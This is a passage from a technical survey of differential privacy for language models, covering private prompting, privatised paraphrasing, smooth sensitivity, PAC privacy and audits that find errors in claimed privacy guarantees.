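| Noisy voting | 65.5% | 46.3% | 52.4% |
| Product of experts | 86.3% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary prompt, no privacy | 87.5% | 89.9% | 80.5% |

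With 25 examples the two private methods were within about 2 points of each other, because more votes make up for the lost detail.

The product of experts comes this close to the non-private accuracy partly because ε = 4 is a large privacy budget for a single word. In a stricter test, a model had to match pictures to five invented names at ε = 1. With 4 examples, grouped in pairs, there are only two predictions to multiply. Even if both gave the right name a probability of 1, the combined output could make it at most e times as likely as each of the others, which limits its probability to 40%. The measured accuracy was 35.1%. With 20 examples it rose to 78.7%, compared with 89.8% for an ordinary prompt.

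The examples also became harder to detect. In a test with arithmetic questions, a membership inference attack on the unprotected model had an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. At ε = 1, the AUC fell to 0.54.

Every answer in these tests was a single token, and the arithmetic test required only the first digit. If a model generated 100 tokens from 8 examples, with a total ε of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best token could be at most 1.9 times as likely as the worst. Without a public model to fall back on, the result would be gibberish. Privacy loss also adds up over repeated questions. Ten answers from the same examples, each with ε = 4, have a total ε of 40 by simple addition.

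### Releasing an average activation once

An owner who expects many questions can add the noise once, inside the model, as Alrawajfeh and colleagues did for tables. As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. The average activation over many examples can represent what they have in common, such as a task or a style, and adding that average to the model's activations can steer later answers toward it.

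To make the average private, the owner runs the model on each of m records, shrinks each activation at a chosen layer to length C if it is longer, averages the results and adds Gaussian noise to every entry. Replacing a record moves the average by at most 2C/m, so noise with standard deviation σ gives

ρ = 2C² / (m²σ²).

If the model's weights and the rest of the prompt contain none of the private records, every later answer is post-processing of this one noisy list. The owner can then answer any number of questions, at any length and temperature, and use top-k sampling without restriction.

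The total noise grows with the number of entries in an activation. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ has to be about 10.7C/m, so the noise vector for an activation with 2,048 entries has a length of about 480C/m. This is about 5% of the clip bound with 10,000 records, but 60 times the clip bound with 8 records, which is too much noise to recover the average. Even without noise, averaging would lose most of the detail in individual records. The method therefore suits a large collection whose records have a common pattern, while *InvisibleInk* can write a few hundred tokens from a handful of documents.

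## Does clipping protect a single document that a model rewrites?

Clipping can give a single rewritten document a formal guarantee, but every published method that keeps the text readable has an ε far too large to be useful. Methods that write from many records average them, so each record changes the result only a little. Someone who wants to send one message to a cloud service has no other records to average it with. A small model on the sender's device can paraphrase the message first, so the service receives only the paraphrase.

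The relevant guarantee is local differential privacy, which treats any two texts as neighbours. *When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) gives the example of ATIS, a collection of airline requests with 941 different words and up to 46 words per request. Those words could form about 6 × 10¹³⁶ requests of the maximum length. With a small ε, a paraphrase about flying from Tacoma to San Jose would have to be almost as likely if the original request had been about Phoenix and San Diego, but a useful paraphrase has to depend on what the person wrote.

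### Paraphrasing with clipped logits

DP-Prompt, which Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, introduced, asks a language model to paraphrase a document. It clips each logit to a range from b₁ to b₂ and samples every token at temperature T. Changing the document can move a logit across the whole range, so the sensitivity is b₂ − b₁. For a paraphrase of n tokens, the guarantee is

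ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T.

The version of the theorem in the paper's appendix omits the 2, but the proof includes it.

If the range is 10 wide and the temperature is 1, each token has an ε of 20, and 100 tokens have an ε of 2,000 by simple addition. Better accounting barely lowers the total when the privacy loss per token is this large. The exact zCDP formula for a bounded range of 20 gives a ρ of about 16 per token, so the total ε is about 1,900 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Reducing the total ε to 1 at the same δ would require a temperature of about 535, and the most likely token would then be at most 2% more likely than the least likely one.

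Changing the clip bounds doesn't solve this, because giving one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 a probability of 90% requires an ε of at least 25 per token, whatever the clipping range and temperature. According to *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024), the DP-Prompt paper used even higher values of 137 and 206 per token, which add up to 13,700 and 20,600 over 100 tokens.

The main DP-Prompt experiments did not clip the logits. ChatGPT's logits were not available, and Utpala and colleagues left their open models unclipped for a fair comparison. They argue that the guarantee still holds because a computer can only store numbers within a certain range. This is true, but the open models ran in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504, so each token would have an ε of about 262,000 at a temperature of 1, which is far too large to give meaningful privacy. Utpala and colleagues also acknowledge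 that sending a private document to ChatGPT for paraphrasing defeats the purpose of local privacy.

### What attackers learn from the paraphrases

Utpala and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell which of ten people had written a film review. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.99 on the original reviews. ChatGPT's paraphrases at a temperature of 1.5 reduced the score by 54% when the classifier had trained on original reviews, but by only 10%, to about 0.89, when it had trained on paraphrases. The second result is more relevant because a real attacker could easily collect paraphrases to train on.

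Higher temperatures hid the authors better but also removed the content. With clipped logits and a temperature of 1.75, paraphrases by the open model Flan-T5 reduced the score for identifying authors to 0.11, close to chance. A classifier trained on the same paraphrases to tell positive reviews from negative ones scored 0.51, also close to chance.

A control experiment by Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024), in *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box*, helps to show where the protection comes from. They paraphrased blog posts with a smaller Flan-T5 model in three ways: DP-Prompt with clipping to a range 26.7 wide, the same temperatures without clipping, and ordinary top-k sampling. In the table, similarity measures how close the paraphrase is in meaning to the original, and lower perplexity indicates more natural text. The last column gives the F1 score, out of 100, of a classifier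 trained on paraphrases to recognise ten bloggers.

| Text | Similarity | Perplexity | Author identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 1.00 | 41 | 66.5 |
| Clipped, ε = 25 per token | 0.59 | 8,770 | 2.7 |
| Same temperature, unclipped | 0.35 | 16,926 | 2.7 |
| Clipped, ε = 50 per token | 0.60 | 1,234 | 33.5 |
| Same temperature, unclipped | 0.60 | 1,380 | 33.3 |
| Clipped, ε = 100 per token | 0.81 | 928 | 52.8 |
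| Same temperature, unclipped | 0.81 | 982 | 54.8 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 3 | 0.79 | 837 | 49.9 |

At ε = 50 and above, clipping made little difference to the text or the attack, although the stated guarantee depends on it. Top-3 sampling, whose privacy loss can be infinite, protected authors about as well as DP-Prompt at ε = 100, with similar text quality. Most of the measured protection at these settings therefore came from paraphrasing and random sampling, which would have helped without any guarantee. The protection was modest, and at ε = 100 a classifier that guessed the blogger's age did slightly better on the paraphrases than on the originals.

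The author classifier failed only at ε = 25, where the paraphrases were barely readable. Clipping seems to have improved the text at this setting, which is surprising because it shrinks the differences between logits and so should make the choice of tokens more random.

### Rewriting only the sensitive phrases

One way to reduce the total ε is to rewrite fewer tokens. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DAMPER, which detects sensitive phrases in a medical or legal query, rewrites them with clipped logits and copies everything else word for word. On medical queries, DAMPER had an ε of 2.88 per rewritten token. A cloud model reached 78.1% accuracy with the rewritten queries, compared with 87.6% with the originals and 29.6% with DP-Prompt's paraphrases.

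The guarantee applies only to texts that differ within the detected phrases. If the detector misses a diagnosis, the service receives it unchanged. At the stated ε of 2.88 per token, the most likely token can be only 4.2 times as likely as the least likely one. The rewriting model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, so its replacements should be almost random. Yet training it to write better replacements raised accuracy on a mixture of medical and legal queries from 66.1% to 78.3%, which suggests that the true ε was higher.

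### Adding noise to an internal representation

Other rewriters add noise inside the model instead of at each token. ADePT, which Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy published in 2021, uses an encoder to turn a text into a vector of n numbers. If the vector's norm is greater than C, ADePT scales the vector down to norm C. It then adds Laplace noise to every number, and a decoder writes a new text from the result. The guarantee covers the whole text, however long it is, because decoding is post-processing.

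ADePT gave the sensitivity as 2C, since two points in a ball of radius C can be at most 2C apart. But that is the straight-line distance, and Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. Habernal gives a counterexample in two dimensions. The points (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3) both have a length of about 0.94C, so ADePT's clipping leaves them unchanged. Each coordinate differs by 4C/3, so the changes add up to 8C/3, which is more than 2C.

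The worst case is a list in which every number is C/√n, compared with its negative. Each of the n numbers then changes by 2C/√n, so the correct sensitivity is

Δ₁ = n · 2C/√n = 2C√n.

ADePT's noise was therefore too small by a factor of √n. For lists of 32 to 1,024 numbers, the true ε is about 6 to 32 times the stated one. Habernal simulated such lists and found that almost every pair of 32-number lists broke the claimed limit when nothing kept the numbers close to zero. A follow-up, *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* (2022), confirmed the violation by carrying out an attack. Multiplying the noise by √n would restore the guarantee, as would clipping the sum of absolute values instead of the length. Gaussian noise would also work, because the sensitivity that determines its scale is 2C.

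In *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy*, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2023) applied the idea to BART, a larger model that encodes each token as 768 numbers. They found that shrinking the whole list ruined the model's output even before they added noise, so they instead clipped each number to the range −C to C, which left most of them unchanged. For a list of n numbers, the sensitivity is then 2Cn for Laplace noise and 2C√n for Gaussian noise.

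A text of 20 tokens is represented by 15,360 numbers, so they also removed about three quarters of them and retrained the model to work without them. With C = 0.1, this reduced the Gaussian sensitivity from 24.8 to 12.1. At ε = 500 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise on each number then has a standard deviation of about 0.44, more than four times the clip bound. (The paper calls this a variance, but it fits the formula only as a standard deviation.) At ε = 1, the standard deviation would be about 45, or 450 times the clip bound.

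The rewritten texts were useful only when ε was in the hundreds. On Snips, a set of short commands to a voice assistant, a classifier trained on rewritten texts had an F1 score of 0.65 at ε = 500, compared with 0.98 for the originals. On Amazon reviews, the score was 0.82 at ε = 250 but 0.33 at ε = 100. Igamberdiev and Habernal conclude that even their lowest values of ε are too high for real applications.

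### Clipping the parameters of an embedding

*Nonparametric Variational Differential Privacy via Embedding Parameter Clipping* (El Zein, Kumar and Henderson, 2026) describes a method that clips the parameters of a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. A network turns each text into a set of means, standard deviations and weights. The system then draws a random embedding from the distribution they define and shares that embedding instead of the text. The method limits the length of each mean, keeps the weights within a range, and sets a minimum for the standard deviations so that the noise cannot become too small.

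This sharply reduced the largest Rényi divergence between texts. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition test, the divergence fell from 0.34 to 0.013 with a BERT model, while accuracy barely changed. These figures are the largest values found among pairs of test texts. Local differential privacy covers every possible pair, so the figures do not establish it.

The order is also low, at 1.1, so even if the limit of 0.013 held for all texts, the standard conversion would give an ε of about 115 at δ = 10⁻⁵. El Zein and colleagues instead report an ε of 10.6 under Bayesian differential privacy, which compares a person's text with one drawn at random from a population. This definition gives much weaker protection to an unusual text that would rarely or never be drawn from that population.

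### Can a very large epsilon still protect anyone?

Taken at face value, a guarantee with ε in the hundreds is empty. Even at ε = 7, an attacker could choose correctly between two equally likely possibilities 99.9% of the time. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) call guarantees at that level "essentially vacuous" in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*. Igamberdiev and Habernal describe the bound at ε = 250 as very weak, but add that it may still provide some protection in practice.

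Measured protection can be much better than the formula suggests. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues tested six rewriters in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) by giving an attacker a rewritten text and two possible originals. If the attacker is right with probability p, the rewriter's ε must be at least ln(p/(1 − p)), apart from a small correction for δ. This lower limit was close to zero for texts from DP-BART and a corrected version of ADePT, even at a stated ε of 1,000 or more.

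But the decoder, not the noise, protected those texts. It often wrote generic sentences unrelated to the original, so the information was lost. When the attacker saw the noisy internal numbers instead of the finished text, identification was almost perfect at high ε. DP-BART's noise at ε = 500 is large for each number, but two texts at opposite extremes are still about 28 standard deviations apart across all 3,640 numbers. When ε rose from 1,000 to 2,500, DP-BART's rewritten texts became less useful and harder to match to their originals, even though the noise had decreased.

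By contrast, at a stated ε of 1,000 per token, DP-Prompt returned a review with only some capital letters changed. The review asked readers not to share the writer's name or email address. A large ε fits this result. If each of 20 tokens has a probability near 1 given this review and 1 in 100 given another, the privacy loss over those tokens alone is about 92.

Lowy and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a large ε can still protect people whose records are in a large dataset. The usual definition assumes that the attacker knows every other record, but a real attacker may know only the population the records came from. For some datasets, they calculate that an exponential mechanism with ε = 7.5 protects against such an attacker as well as ε = 0.1 would suggest. With a single document, there are no other records to be uncertain about, and they prove that their weaker definition is then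 equivalent to the usual one, apart from a factor of 2 in δ. A large ε could then protect the document only if real texts are much harder to tell apart than the worst pair.

A failed attack is not enough to show that clipping protects a document. The audit by Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues used 10,000 trials per test, so it could not have shown an ε above about 7.5, even if the attacker was always right. A stronger attacker may also succeed where earlier ones failed. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, found that language models could recover private text from sanitised prompts after seeing examples of original texts paired with their sanitised versions. The private texts had been in the models' training data, which makes the attack easier, but differential privacy is supposed to hold whatever the attacker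 already knows.

Anyone with access to a rewriter that samples tokens can test it more directly by running it on two possible originals and adding up the differences in the log-probability of each token in the paraphrase. The sum is the exact privacy loss for that pair and that output, and the number of trials doesn't limit how large it can be. If the sum stayed small even for pairs chosen to make it large, the stated ε would probably be a gross overestimate. Frequent large sums would show that the texts are exposed. The equivalent test for DP-BART measures how far apart the clipped internal numbers of real texts are, relative to the noise. Small losses on every pair tested would still not guarantee privacy.

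## Can the noise be matched to how much the answers actually vary?

An owner can match the noise to how much the answers actually vary, but must then either hide that variation too or accept a weaker guarantee than differential privacy. This can greatly reduce the noise, because noise set for the worst case is often far larger than any record's actual influence. Suppose a classifier answers 0 or 1. In principle one record could flip the answer, so the sensitivity is 1. For ε = 1, the owner adds Laplace noise of scale 1 and reports 1 if the result is above 0.5. The reported answer then differs from the model's about 30% of the time, even on questions where no single record could change the model's answer.

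### Local and smooth sensitivity

The local sensitivity of a dataset D is the largest change that one record can make starting from D:

LS(D) = max |f(D) − f(D′)|, over all neighbours D′ of D.

The ordinary sensitivity, often called global, is the largest local sensitivity of any dataset.

Scaling the noise to the local sensitivity is unsafe, because the amount of noise then depends on the private records. Suppose the classifier answers 0 on D and on every neighbour of D. The local sensitivity at D is 0, so the owner adds no noise and the answer is always 0. But some neighbour D′ may have a neighbour on which the classifier answers 1. The local sensitivity at D′ is then 1, so the owner adds noise, and the answer is 1 about 30% of the time. Anyone who receives a 1 knows the dataset was not D. The privacy loss from that answer is infinite, and δ would have to be at least about 0.30 for the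 guarantee to hold.

Kobbi Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith proposed a remedy in 2007, called smooth sensitivity. It takes account of sensitive datasets further away, but gives them less weight the more records one would have to change to reach them:

S(D) = max e^(−β·d(D, D″)) · LS(D″), over all datasets D″,

where d counts the records that differ. S(D) is never below the local sensitivity. Between neighbours it changes by a factor of at most e^β, because moving to a neighbour changes every distance by at most 1. The amount of noise therefore reveals very little.

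The guarantee also depends on the shape of the noise. A slight change in the scale of Laplace noise changes the probability of distant outputs by a factor that grows without limit as they get farther away, so Laplace noise gives only an (ε, δ) guarantee here. Cauchy noise has much heavier tails, which keep this factor bounded, and it gives pure differential privacy with β = ε/6 and a scale of 6S(D)/ε.

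If no change of r or fewer records can alter a label, the nearest dataset with a local sensitivity of 1 is r changes away, so S(D) = e^(−εr/6). At ε = 1, the formulas give:

| Changes the label can withstand | How often Cauchy noise flips it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.1% |

Ordinary Laplace noise flips the label 30% of the time, and smooth sensitivity improves on that only if the label can withstand at least 13 changes. For the noise to flip fewer than 1% of answers, the label must withstand about 36 changes at ε = 1 and about 500 at the stronger privacy level of ε = 0.1.

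### Certified limits on a prediction

Finding r is difficult because no one can retrain a neural network on every dataset that differs in 20 records. Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) compute a lower bound on r in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*.

Their method tracks an interval for each network parameter that contains every value the parameter could have reached if someone had added up to k records and removed up to k others. Training clips each entry of each record's gradient to the range from −γ to γ, which limits what an unknown new record could contribute. To find the lowest possible average gradient, the method replaces the k largest contributions with −γ. To find the highest, it replaces the k smallest with γ. The gradients depend on parameters known only to lie within intervals, so the method carries the intervals through every layer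 of the network. After training, it carries them through the network again for each question. If every parameter setting in the intervals gives the same label, no such change to the records could have altered that label.

In the largest image test, Wicker and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on public retinal scans that excluded one kind of abnormality, then fine-tuned its last layers on 7,754 private scans showing that abnormality. For small k, they certified well over 90% of the test predictions. Accuracy stayed high at values of ε up to ten times smaller when they scaled the noise to the smooth sensitivity rather than the global sensitivity.

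In another experiment, a small network classified film reviews as positive or negative. GPT-2 turned each review into 768 numbers, and the network, which had one layer of 100 units, learned from those, so the certificates cover the network but not GPT-2. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, and some predictions could withstand 50 changes. One certified training run took 55 seconds, compared with 25 for an ordinary one.

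The intervals widen with every layer and every training step, so the method works better with shallow networks and short training. On a table of 5.4 million credit-card records, a four-layer network needed batches of over a million records for 95% of its predictions to withstand 50 changes.

The paper's formula for smooth sensitivity shrinks faster than the standard one, as e^(−2β(r+1)) instead of e^(−βr). For a single label with Cauchy noise, this is harmless at ordinary values of ε because the standard constants are larger than they need to be. But Wicker and colleagues recommend testing ten or fewer values of k to save time, and gaps between the tested values can break the privacy guarantee. If the owner tests only 10 and 20, a dataset whose label can withstand 20 changes is treated as withstanding 20, while a neighbour whose label can withstand 19 is treated as withstanding only 10. At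 a stated ε of 1, the noise set by their formula then flips the label 0.35% of the time on the first dataset and 9.5% on the second, which is a privacy loss of 3.3. Testing every k up to the maximum would prevent such jumps.

They also use the certificates to claim a smaller ε for stable predictions while keeping the noise at its worst-case level. With noise set for ε = 1 and a label that can withstand 50 changes, the claimed ε is about 0.39 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This figure applies to one question on one dataset and depends on the private records, as does the lower privacy loss that PATE reports when votes agree.

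### Estimating the sensitivity from samples

An easier approach is to estimate the sensitivity on made-up data. In *Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling*, Rubinstein and Aldà (2017) draw n + 1 records from a chosen distribution, run the computation on the first n, then replace the nth record with the spare one and run the computation again. They repeat this m times, sort the changes in output by size and use one of the largest as the sensitivity. The method works on black-box code and doesn't use the private data to estimate the sensitivity.

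The result is random differential privacy, the weaker guarantee that Yang and colleagues' method also gave. Here the usual limit must hold for all but a fraction γ of the neighbouring pairs that the distribution would produce. This guarantee can cover responses with no maximum. For the average of 1,000 loan default times from an exponential distribution with mean 1, a sensitivity of 0.0046 is enough for γ = 0.01, although the global sensitivity is infinite.

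In a test with a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, the estimated sensitivity was about 0.01. The best proven bound was around 20 or more, so the estimate allowed about 2,000 times less noise.

However, a small γ requires many training runs. By Rubinstein and Aldà's formula, γ = 0.05 takes about 1,300 pairs of runs and γ = 0.01 about 42,000. The guarantee also depends on choosing the right distribution. Rubinstein and Aldà prove that a mismatch of τ per record, measured as a mean log-ratio of probabilities, can increase γ by as much as √((n + 1)τ/2). With 1,000 records, a τ of 0.0001 can increase γ by as much as 0.22.

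### Medians and guarantees after the fact

For generated text, the owner can reduce local sensitivity by having the service take the median of its logits instead of the average. Suppose logits are clipped to between −10 and 10, and five private prompts give a token clipped logits of 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 8.0. Replacing one record can move the average of any five clipped logits by up to 4. It can move the median of these particular logits by only 0.1, because the median can go no further than the next value in the list. The median's global sensitivity is much worse, at 20, because if three logits were −10 and two were 10, replacing one record could move the median from −10 to 10.

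A median therefore helps only when the prompts produce similar outputs. In *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, Amin and colleagues (2025) make this more likely by grouping similar records into the same batch, and then compute the medians privately.

Their guarantee depends on the data and holds after the fact, meaning that each output gets its own ε, which limits the privacy loss of that output. A text on which the prompts agreed might have an ε of 2, and another from the same procedure an ε of 9. The owner learns the value only once the text exists, so this suits someone who can give up a planned privacy budget and accept whatever ε results, but not someone who has to promise a fixed ε beforehand.

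### PAC privacy

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) privacy, which limits how often an attacker can succeed at a given task, such as telling whether the secret data includes Alice's record. Instead of comparing neighbouring datasets, as differential privacy does, it assumes that the owner draws the secret data at random from a distribution the attacker knows. The attacker also knows how the service works, sees its answers and has unlimited computing power.

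In practice the owner creates the randomness. Zhu and colleagues form overlapping subsets from a fixed pool of records, with each record in exactly half of the subsets. They pick one subset at random, keep the choice secret, and answer every question from the model trained on it. Before seeing any answers, an attacker has exactly a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether Alice's record is in that subset.

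The limit on what the answers add is a limit on mutual information, which is the average of

ln( Pr[y | s] / Pr[y] )

over secrets s and answers y. It measures how much an answer typically changes the attacker's beliefs. If the mutual information is at most B, the attacker's success rate p at membership inference satisfies

p · ln(2p) + (1 − p) · ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ B.

For small B, this means p is at most about 1/2 + √(B/2). Other attacks have similar limits, each starting from the attack's success rate before the attacker sees the answers.

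The noise depends on the variance of the answers across the subsets. If a numerical answer has variance v and the owner adds Gaussian noise with variance σ², the mutual information is at most ½ · ln(1 + v/σ²), which is never more than v/(2σ²). A noise variance of

σ² = v/(2B)

is therefore enough. For example, suppose a score between 0 and 1 varies across subsets with a standard deviation of 0.01. With B = 0.005, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and membership inference succeeds at most 55% of the time. Differential privacy gives the same limit at ε = 0.2, where Laplace noise for a sensitivity of 1 has a standard deviation of about 7.

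For a list of scores, the owner finds the independent directions in which the list varies, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and adds noise in direction i with variance

√λᵢ · (√λ₁ + √λ₂ + …) / (2B).

Directions in which the answers never vary get no noise, so a long list of answers that varies in only a few directions needs little noise. Gaussian noise for differential privacy, by contrast, goes into every entry. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) notes that the noise formula is only a sufficient condition. The formula treats the outputs as if they were normally distributed, so it can add more noise than B requires.

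If there are few possible subsets, the owner can run every model and calculate the variance exactly. Otherwise the owner has to estimate it from a sample of subsets. Xiao and Devadas' proof then requires the answers to be bounded in size, because the sample could otherwise miss a rare, very large answer.

### Many questions about one secret

A service has to answer many questions, and an attacker can choose each one after seeing earlier answers. Suppose there are 128 subsets and the attacker has narrowed them down to two. The attacker then asks a question to which one of the two remaining models answers 1 and the other 127 models answer 0. The variance of the answers is 0.008 across all 128 models but 0.25 across the remaining two, so noise based on the original variance would be far too small.

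Drawing a new subset for each question doesn't solve this. After ten draws, 99.9% of the records would have contributed to at least one answer, so anyone who guessed that a record had contributed would almost always be right.

Zhu and colleagues keep one subset and have the service track the attacker's beliefs. After every answer, the service uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each subset, then calculates the next variance from those probabilities. They prove that the limits then add up, so T answers, each limited to b, have a total mutual information of at most bT. With b = 2⁻³², the total for a million answers is at most 0.00023, which limits the success rate of membership inference to 51.08%.

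### Why PAC privacy does not imply differential privacy

When all the models agree, PAC privacy adds no noise. Local sensitivity was unsafe because it did the same, even though the models might disagree on a neighbouring pool. PAC privacy permits this because it assumes the attacker already knows the pool and is uncertain only about which subset the owner drew. If only one dataset is possible, the mutual information is zero, and PAC privacy would let the owner publish the whole dataset.

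*PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model in small steps, each forwards or backwards along a random direction. In one version, each step goes the way that most of 128 subsets favour, regardless of which subset is the secret. The finished model therefore contains no information about which subset was chosen, and no attack can identify its members more than 50% of the time. With a model of 6.7 billion parameters, this version scored 91.6% on a sentiment test, compared with 93.6% for similar training without privacy.

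But every step uses all 1,000 records in the pool. If the subsets are almost evenly split, adding one record to the pool can reverse the majority and therefore the step, so the privacy loss between the pools with and without that record is infinite. Ertan and colleagues say that their guarantee does not limit what the model reveals about the pool. Nine membership inference attacks did no better than chance, but they tested only which records were in the chosen subset.

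The guarantee also assumes that the attacker has no other source of information about the subset. With 128 possible subsets, learning whether one person's record was used rules out about half of those that remain. Someone who knows this for about ten people can usually identify the subset, and therefore tell whether anyone else's record was used, without asking any questions. Differential privacy, by contrast, holds even if the attacker knows every record but one.

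Mutual information is also an average, so a service that reveals the exact subset once in a thousand answers, and nothing the rest of the time, has a mutual information of only 0.005 per answer.

Differential privacy limits mutual information, but the general bound is loose. Xiao and Devadas give a limit of ε²n²/2 for n records, which is 5,000 when ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000.

### Generating text with 128 models

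Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, applied the method to text generation. Their pool had 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 artificial test records. They formed 128 subsets, with every record in exactly 64, and trained a small set of added weights for GPT-2 on each. To generate a token, the service

1. takes the 200 most likely tokens according to the public GPT-2,
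2. has each of the 128 models vote for one of them,
3. adds noise to the secret model's vote, based on how much the votes differ, and
4. releases the token with the highest noisy score and updates the probabilities of the subsets.

All 128 models agreed on 83% of tokens, so those tokens needed no noise. On the rest, the noise at b = 2⁻³² typically had a standard deviation of about 21,000, while each vote counted as 1. The service was therefore in effect picking at random among the tokens that had received votes, usually two.

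This did little damage because the disputed tokens were hard to predict anyway. In a test with sampled text, the noise reduced accuracy on those tokens from 14.7% to 14.0%. For 70% of them, no model had voted for the right token. The overall accuracies at predicting the next token were:

| Model | Choosing the top token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | 38.2% | 25.6% |
| One model trained on all the articles | 43.9% | 31.5% |
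| Models trained on half the articles, no noise | 42.8% | 30.7% |
| The same with noise, b = 2⁻³² | 42.4% | 30.6% |

The service kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning when it chose the top token, and most of the loss came from training on half the articles. It kept 84% when it sampled. The 51.08% limit on membership inference after a million tokens is a proven bound, not the result of an attack.

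If each model sampled tokens using its own random numbers, similar models would often pick different tokens, and the service would add noise for disagreements that had nothing to do with the records. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani therefore gave all the models the same random numbers at each step. Each model still samples from its own probabilities, but models with similar probabilities usually choose the same token. The random numbers don't depend on the secret, so they reveal nothing about it.

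The service could also calculate how much the probabilities it assigned to the possible subsets had changed. By this measure, the mutual information was only about 17% of the recorded total, probably because every token adds b to the total even when the models agree. Generating each token took about five times as long with 128 models as with one.

### The comparison with PMixED

PMixED mixes private models with a public one under differential privacy, and the private models contribute less as the number of tokens grows. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared it with the PAC method on the same articles, setting both to limit the success rate of membership inference to 73.1%, which corresponds to ε of about 1. With sampling, the PAC method's accuracy was 30.9% for both 100 tokens and a million. PMixED's accuracy fell from 26.4% to 24.5%, almost the same as the public model's 24.4%. For a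 million tokens, its best setting used no private model on 85% of them. These figures use the more favourable reading of PMixED's privacy budget.

The comparison could use at most 32 PMixED models, compared with 80 in the original work, because PMixED needs separate articles for each model and only 2,048 were available. It also left out AdaPMixED, which usually has a lower privacy loss. More importantly, the two methods match only in their limit on membership inference. PMixED also aims to protect a record from someone who knows all the others, and to limit the effect of adding that record to the pool. The PAC method does neither, and this weaker guarantee partly explains its higher accuracy.

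### A memorised string

A test with memorised text shows what the weaker guarantee can mean. None of the 128 models learned the artificial test records on its own, even when a record appeared 64 times, so Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced the 64 models whose subsets contained a given record to vote for its secret token whenever the right prompt appeared.

Without noise, the answer revealed membership almost perfectly. At b = 2⁻¹⁶, it revealed nothing measurable about membership, but the service still released the secret token 49–51% of the time when the chosen subset contained the record and 51% of the time when it didn't. Half the models voted for the token, and the noise made the choice between the two sides almost random.

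Under PAC privacy this counts as success, because the token appears equally often whichever subset the owner drew. Differential privacy would compare this pool with one that never contained the record, where no model would vote for the token. The token's probability would fall from about 50% to zero, so δ would have to be about 0.5. Each test released only one token. If the other models never voted for the secret's tokens, an attempt to extract a ten-token secret would succeed about once in 1,000 tries, but an attacker allowed a million tokens could make many thousands of attempts.

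## How do claimed guarantees fail, and how are they checked?

A claimed guarantee can fail because its proof contains a mistake, or because the implemented mechanism differs from the one in the proof. Auditors check a guarantee by attacking the mechanism and measuring how often the attack succeeds. If it succeeds more often than the guarantee allows, the claim is false.

### Errors in the sensitivity or the noise

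ADePT added too little noise because it used the wrong measure of distance, and redrawing Laplace noise weakens a guarantee unless the owner increases the scale. A less obvious error comes from the definition of neighbouring datasets. When a model averages clipped logits over m documents, replacing a document with a blank that contributes zero gives a sensitivity of C/m, but replacing it with an empty string gives 2C/m. An owner who promises the empty-string guarantee but calculates with C/m reports half the true ε under pure differential privacy. Under zCDP, the true ρ is four times the stated one, so at δ = 10⁻⁶ a stated ε of 1 is really 2.0 and a stated ε of 10 is really 22.7.

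The experiments in *InvisibleInk* deliberately used the smaller sensitivity for Amin and colleagues' method, giving it a factor-of-2 advantage. AugPE got an advantage of √2. In AugPE, each private document votes for the most similar of several synthetic texts, and the owner adds Gaussian noise to the counts. Adding a document raises one count by 1, but replacing one document with another can also lower a second count by 1, which moves the counts a straight-line distance of √2. If the noise is set for a distance of 1, a stated ε of 10 is really 14.9. These advantages make *InvisibleInk*'s lead more convincing, but they also make the older methods' true ε values higher than the ones in the comparison.

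*SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2025) found that a published method for answering questions from private examples used the wrong sensitivity. The method divides the examples into T groups and has a language model answer from each group. It turns each answer into a vector of length 1, averages the vectors and adds Gaussian noise. Two vectors of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, so one example can move the average by up to 2/T, but the original analysis used a sensitivity of 1. The method therefore adds more noise than necessary when T is above 2, and only half the necessary noise when T is 1. With one group and a stated ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the true ε is about 19. An attack by Xia and colleagues showed that it was at least about 13.

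They also found that the standard formula for Gaussian noise, which is proven only for ε below 1, can add too little noise at larger values. At δ = 10⁻⁵, it still gives enough noise for ε = 8, but at a stated ε of 16 the true ε is about 18.9. They demonstrated an ε of 17.3 by attacking a voting method that used this formula.

Programmers can also confuse the variance of the noise with its standard deviation, σ. Using σ² instead of σ adds too much noise when σ should be above 1, which harms only accuracy, but too little when σ should be below 1. Xia and colleagues planted this bug in a voting method with a stated ε of 8, which made σ 0.72 instead of 0.85. Their audit demonstrated an ε of 9.6. Tests at small values of ε would have missed the bug, because σ is then above 1.

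### Settings that depend on the private data

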